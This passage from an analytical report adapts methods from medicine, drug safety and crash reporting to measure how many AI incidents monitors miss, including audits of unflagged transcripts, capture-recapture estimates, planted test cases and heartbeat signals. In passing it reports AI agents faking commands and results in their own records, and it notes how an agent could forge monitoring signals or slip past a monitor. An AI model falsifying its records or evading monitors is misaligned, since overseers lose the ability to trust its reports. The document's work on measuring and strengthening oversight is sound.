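| Method | Events found | Sensitivity at one hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger-based chart review | 354 | 94.9% |
| Automated screen of discharge codes | 35 | 5.8% |
| Voluntary staff reports | 4 | 0% |

The sensitivities come from a more thorough review of all the information one hospital had about its patients. Each sensitivity is the share of harmed patients whom a method identified, so a method that found only one of a patient's three events still counts as having identified that patient.

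The trigger tool did much worse on deaths. Eight events were in the most severe category, and according to the study, the tool found four of them and the screen of discharge codes found the other four. These numbers are small, but they are a reason to keep a second method even when the first finds nearly everything else. All three methods depended on documentation, the hospitals had unusually advanced safety programmes, and every author had ties to the institute that developed the tool.

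AI developers could use triggers too. Reviewers might read the full transcript whenever a customer receives a refund, an agent repeatedly tries to quit (as Claude did in the January intrusion), or a user says that an agent deleted something. This method would still miss failures that set off no trigger.

The evidence on medicines covers more countries. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, collected 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study searched intensively for drug reactions and estimated what share never reached the official reporting system. The median share unreported was 94 percent, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 percent. For specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85 percent.

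Multiplying every count by a standard factor would be a mistake. If 82 percent of reactions go unreported, each report represents about six reactions; at 98 percent, it represents 50. The studies used very different methods, so some of the spread in their estimates may come from how hard the researchers looked. Reporting rates can also change over time. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier review that found a strong link between under-reporting and what health professionals know and believe about it. A training campaign could therefore raise the number of reports without any change in the drug.

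### Reports about AI medical devices

In the US, manufacturers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023.

Two product types, a system that identifies microorganisms and a blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of the reports. Babic and colleagues say that fewer than five devices account for more than 98 percent of reports, but the four largest product types in their own table add up to only 82 percent. By either figure, the reports are highly concentrated in a few products. Those products may have more users or more diligent manufacturers, so they aren't necessarily the most dangerous. The database has no figures on use, so nobody can calculate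 a rate from it.

None of the reports gives the location of the event, and 32 percent give no date. Only two reports are classified as deaths, and in both cases the callers did not attribute the death to the device. The form works better for reporting a broken part than for reporting a diagnostic model that becomes less accurate when a hospital's patients change, because that loss of accuracy is not a single event.

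Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched for 903 AI devices in the US reports and in a second source for comparison, safety notices that manufacturers had published in 18 European countries.

| Where the device appeared | Devices | Later or earlier recalled in the US |
|---|---|---|
| US reports only | 36 | 6 |
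| European notices only | 25 | 7 |
| Both | 16 | 8 |
| Neither | 826 | 22 |

Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 appeared in neither database. This is good evidence that a device with no reports may still have a serious problem, but the table doesn't directly measure unreported harm. Some manufacturers may have found a fault and recalled the device before it harmed anyone, and a search by name can miss reports that spell the name differently.

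A rise in reports is also hard to interpret. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes a navigation device for sinus surgery. The US regulator received eight unconfirmed reports about it in the roughly three years before the maker added AI, and at least 100 afterwards. The increase deserves investigation, but surgeons may have used the device more often, or become more willing to report problems once it was sold as AI. A report is also not proof that the AI caused the injury.

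### Reports of automated-driving crashes

Carmakers and robotaxi companies have had to report certain crashes to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, since 2021. An amendment in June 2025 narrowed the rule. A crash involving a driver-assistance system no longer has to be reported just because a vehicle was towed, and minor crashes of self-driving vehicles have to be reported only if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

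Reports of minor crashes could therefore fall even if the cars drove as before. An analyst can apply the new threshold to the old crashes to compare the two periods, but only if the old reports include enough detail to estimate the damage.

Some manufacturers receive crash data from their cars automatically, while others rely on complaints from drivers. Manufacturers with automatic data will report more crashes even if their cars are equally safe. Automatic data can still arrive late. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because the company had reported many crashes several months after they happened. The rules required a report within one or five days of the company learning of a crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

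Police records undercount crashes by human drivers, which can make robotaxis look worse in comparison. NHTSA has estimated that police records omit about 60 percent of crashes that damage only property and about a third of crashes that injure someone. If human drivers and robotaxis each have ten minor crashes per million miles, police records may show four for the human drivers while the robotaxi company reports all ten. Researchers have to correct the human figure before comparing the two, and the correction matters most for minor crashes.

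### Auditing what the monitor did not flag

An AI developer can measure its monitor's sensitivity without an outside database because it has the transcripts that the monitor did not flag. Suppose a monitor examines 1,000,000 transcripts and flags 1,000, and reviewers confirm that 600 of those contain an incident. If the reviewers check only the flagged transcripts, they learn that 60 percent of the flags were correct but not how many incidents the monitor missed.

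They therefore read a random 10,000 of the 999,000 unflagged transcripts and find two more incidents:

missed incidents ≈ 2 × 999,000 / 10,000 ≈ 200

sensitivity ≈ 600 / (600 + 200) = 75%

Two findings are too few for a precise estimate. The 95 percent range for a count of two is about 0.24 to 7.2, so the monitor could have missed anywhere from 24 to 722 incidents, which puts its sensitivity between 45 and 96 percent. Even if the reviewers had found nothing, by the rule of three the monitor could have missed up to 300 incidents, and its sensitivity could be as low as 67 percent.

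Reviewing 100,000 unflagged transcripts and finding 20 incidents would narrow the range to between 66 and 83 percent. At one minute per transcript, the review would take nearly 1,700 hours, roughly a year of work for one person. An organisation that cannot spare that much time can combine several months of audits, provided that the monitor and the kind of use stayed the same.

Sampling heavily from transcripts that the monitor almost flagged helps reviewers decide where to set the threshold. But it does little to rule out incidents that the monitor scored as clearly harmless, as one of Anthropic's monitors would have scored the PyPI attack. Suppose the reviewers take half their sample from the 20,000 transcripts with the highest scores below the threshold, which contain 150 of the 200 missed incidents. They will find about 37 incidents and get a fairly precise estimate for that group. But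 they will have read only 5,000 of the other 979,000 transcripts, and if they find no incidents there, up to about 590 could remain.

Reviewers make mistakes too. If they recognise 80 percent of incidents in both groups, the true totals are 750 flagged and 250 missed, and the sensitivity is still 75 percent. But someone who sees a flag will probably look harder, so reviewers should receive flagged and unflagged transcripts mixed together, without labels. Reviewers' false alarms distort the estimate more. If they wrongly see an incident in 1 of every 10,000 harmless transcripts, that adds about 100 to the estimate of missed incidents, so a second person should check every finding from the unflagged sample.

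An audit also cannot find incidents in transcripts that the company left out, as Anthropic's first search left out the fourth intrusion.

### Estimating the total from two overlapping lists

Sometimes nobody has a complete set of records to sample from. Capture–recapture, a method ecologists developed to count wild animals, needs only two incomplete lists of the same thing. An ecologist catches some fish in a lake, marks and releases them, and later catches a second batch. If 30 percent of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably included about 30 percent of the fish in the lake.

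Suppose one organisation lists 60 AI incidents from court records and another lists 40 from user complaints, with 12 on both lists. The usual formula for small samples is the Chapman estimator:

total = (first list + 1) × (second list + 1) / (overlap + 1) − 1

= 61 × 41 / 13 − 1 ≈ 191

The lists contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different incidents, so about 103 of the estimated 191 are on neither. The approximate 95 percent range for the total is 117 to 265.

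The calculation assumes that the set of incidents did not change between the lists and that the researchers correctly matched incidents across them. If they overlook three of the 12 matches because the lists describe the incidents differently, the estimate rises from 191 to 249. The calculation also assumes that being on one list does not affect an incident's chance of being on the other.

Two databases that rely on the news violate this last assumption badly. Imagine 200 incidents, of which 50 interest journalists and 150 do not. Each database captures 80 percent of the newsworthy incidents and 4 percent of the others. Each then has 46 incidents, and about 32 are on both lists:

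47 × 47 / 33 − 1 ≈ 66

The estimate is 66, but the true total is 200. The large overlap makes the databases look nearly complete because both contain the same newsworthy incidents. Merging the AI Incident Database with the OECD monitor and applying the formula would therefore underestimate the total, probably by a wide margin.

The lists should come from people who learn about incidents in different ways, such as insurers and security teams. Even then, the estimate can be too high or too low. If companies settle some cases in exchange for the victim's silence, those cases may appear in insurers' files but almost never in the press. The overlap between those two lists will then be too small and the estimate too high.

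The medical device data from Ren and colleagues illustrate both problems. The US reports include 52 devices, the European notices include 41, and 16 devices appear in both. These counts give an estimate of 130 devices with a reportable problem, compared with 77 seen. Widely used devices are more likely to appear in both sources, which lowers the estimate, but devices sold only in the US cannot appear in the European notices, which raises it. Without sales data, it is hard to say which effect is larger.

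Researchers also need to publish how many events were found by more than one method. Classen and colleagues apparently credited each event to a single method, since their counts add up to exactly 393. Readers therefore cannot tell how many events two methods found independently, and without that number they cannot estimate how many events all three methods missed.

### Planted test events

A company can test its monitoring system with made-up incidents. For example, staff could write 100 transcripts in which an agent does something forbidden, add them to the normal stream without telling the reviewers, and count how many become confirmed incidents. If 92 do, the estimated sensitivity for cases of this kind is 92 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 85 to 96 percent.

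Planted cases give a more precise answer than an audit of unflagged transcripts because the company can make as many as it likes. They also test every step after the transcript is stored. If the classifier flags all 100 cases and the reviewers close eight of them by mistake, the company learns that it is losing incidents at review. At OpenAI in June, the alert worked but the responders did not see why the message board mattered. A planted case could reveal a weakness like that before a real attack does. Undercover US investigators tested airport security the same way in 2015 and, according to ABC News, got banned items past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

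The usual objection, and a strong one, is that planted cases resemble only failures that somebody has already imagined. If the people who wrote the monitor's rules also write the test cases, a high score may mean only that the cases fit the rules. Suppose the monitor catches 92 percent of planted cases and finds 46 real incidents in a month. If it catches real incidents at the same rate, the total is 50. If it is half as likely to catch a real incident as a planted one, its sensitivity to real incidents is 46 percent and the total is 100.

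Companies can weaken the objection but not remove it. They could have people who have never seen the monitor's rules write the planted cases, or they could plant disguised copies of incidents that outsiders discovered. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tested new monitors on their own past failures. This is worth doing, but it covers only the kinds of failure they have already found. The best check is to compare the monitor's detection rate on planted cases with the rate estimated from an audit of unflagged transcripts. If the monitor catches 92 percent of planted cases but the audit estimates that it catches only 60 percent of real incidents, the planted cases are too easy.

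The company also has to keep a separate, protected list of planted cases so it can remove them from its incident count. Staff may work harder if they suspect a test, and an AI reviewer might recognise an artificial transcript, so the cases should arrive at irregular times and look like ordinary work.

### Continuous signals that the monitor is running

Incidents planted once a month are too infrequent to detect a logger failure promptly, so a company also needs a simple test that runs often. A program can send a harmless, labelled record through every logging route each hour and raise an alarm if the record does not reach the dashboard. With this test, the company whose logger failed on 24 June would have known within about an hour instead of a week.

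Comparing totals from different systems catches partial failures. If the billing system counts 1,000,000 conversations and the monitor received 930,000, then 7 percent are missing, even if the hourly record arrived every time.

False alarms can also help reveal faults in a monitoring system. A monitor that normally raises 100 false flags a week should raise about 14 a day. If flags occur independently, the chance of a day with none is less than one in a million, so a day without flags almost certainly indicates a fault. The check for such days should be automatic, because most teams would welcome a day without alerts and may not investigate it.

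None of these signals shows that the monitor can recognise an incident. The quality gate in *Catching One in Five* ran normally while it passed all 23 defects. A signal is also unreliable if the monitored system can forge it. OpenAI's agents faked commands and results in some of their own records, so an agent that controls a server could perhaps keep sending a reassuring signal from it. The hourly record should come from a machine that the agents cannot reach.

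### What a monitoring report should include

These methods supply most of the figures a reader needs to interpret a low count. The table shows what the chatbot company might have published alongside its count of zero for June.

| Item | Entry for June | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 100,000 conversations | Treating less use as greater safety |
| Coverage | 77% of conversations, all from 1 to 23 June | Assuming that the monitor examined everything |
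| Sensitivity | 75%, with a range of 45 to 96%, from an audit of unflagged conversations | Treating every unflagged conversation as safe |
| Outages | Logger off from 24 to 30 June, after a software update | Treating a week without data as a week without incidents |
| Threshold | Confirmed harm or action outside permissions; near misses counted separately | Comparing periods or companies that count different things |
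| Delay | In past months, 90% of incidents reached the log within 30 days | Treating a recent count as final |

From these entries, a reader can calculate that the incident rate for the first 23 days was probably below 5 in 100,000, or below 9 in 100,000 if sensitivity is at the bottom of its range. These limits do not cover the last week, and if the company publishes early in July, late discoveries could still raise the count.

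AI developers publish parts of this list, mostly in research papers and after incidents. OpenAI has given approximate user numbers, and Anthropic has said how many transcripts it searched for intrusions. The clearest coverage figure is still OpenAI's 20 percent for the runs behind two reported cases.

Sensitivity figures are rarer. Sharma and colleagues gave one for their screening model, but OpenAI gave none with its estimates of users in crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published dates that let outsiders calculate the delays for particular incidents. They have also described some of their thresholds, such as the severity level Anthropic used in its September search. Neither company appears to publish a regular record of monitoring outages, and no major developer appears to publish all six items for the same product and period.

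Companies reasonably worry that attackers could use some of this information. A detailed list of what a monitor misses would help someone avoid it, and so would advance notice of an outage. But an overall sensitivity figure would do little to help an attacker, and a company can disclose an outage after repairing it. It could give the details to a regulator or auditor and publish the totals.
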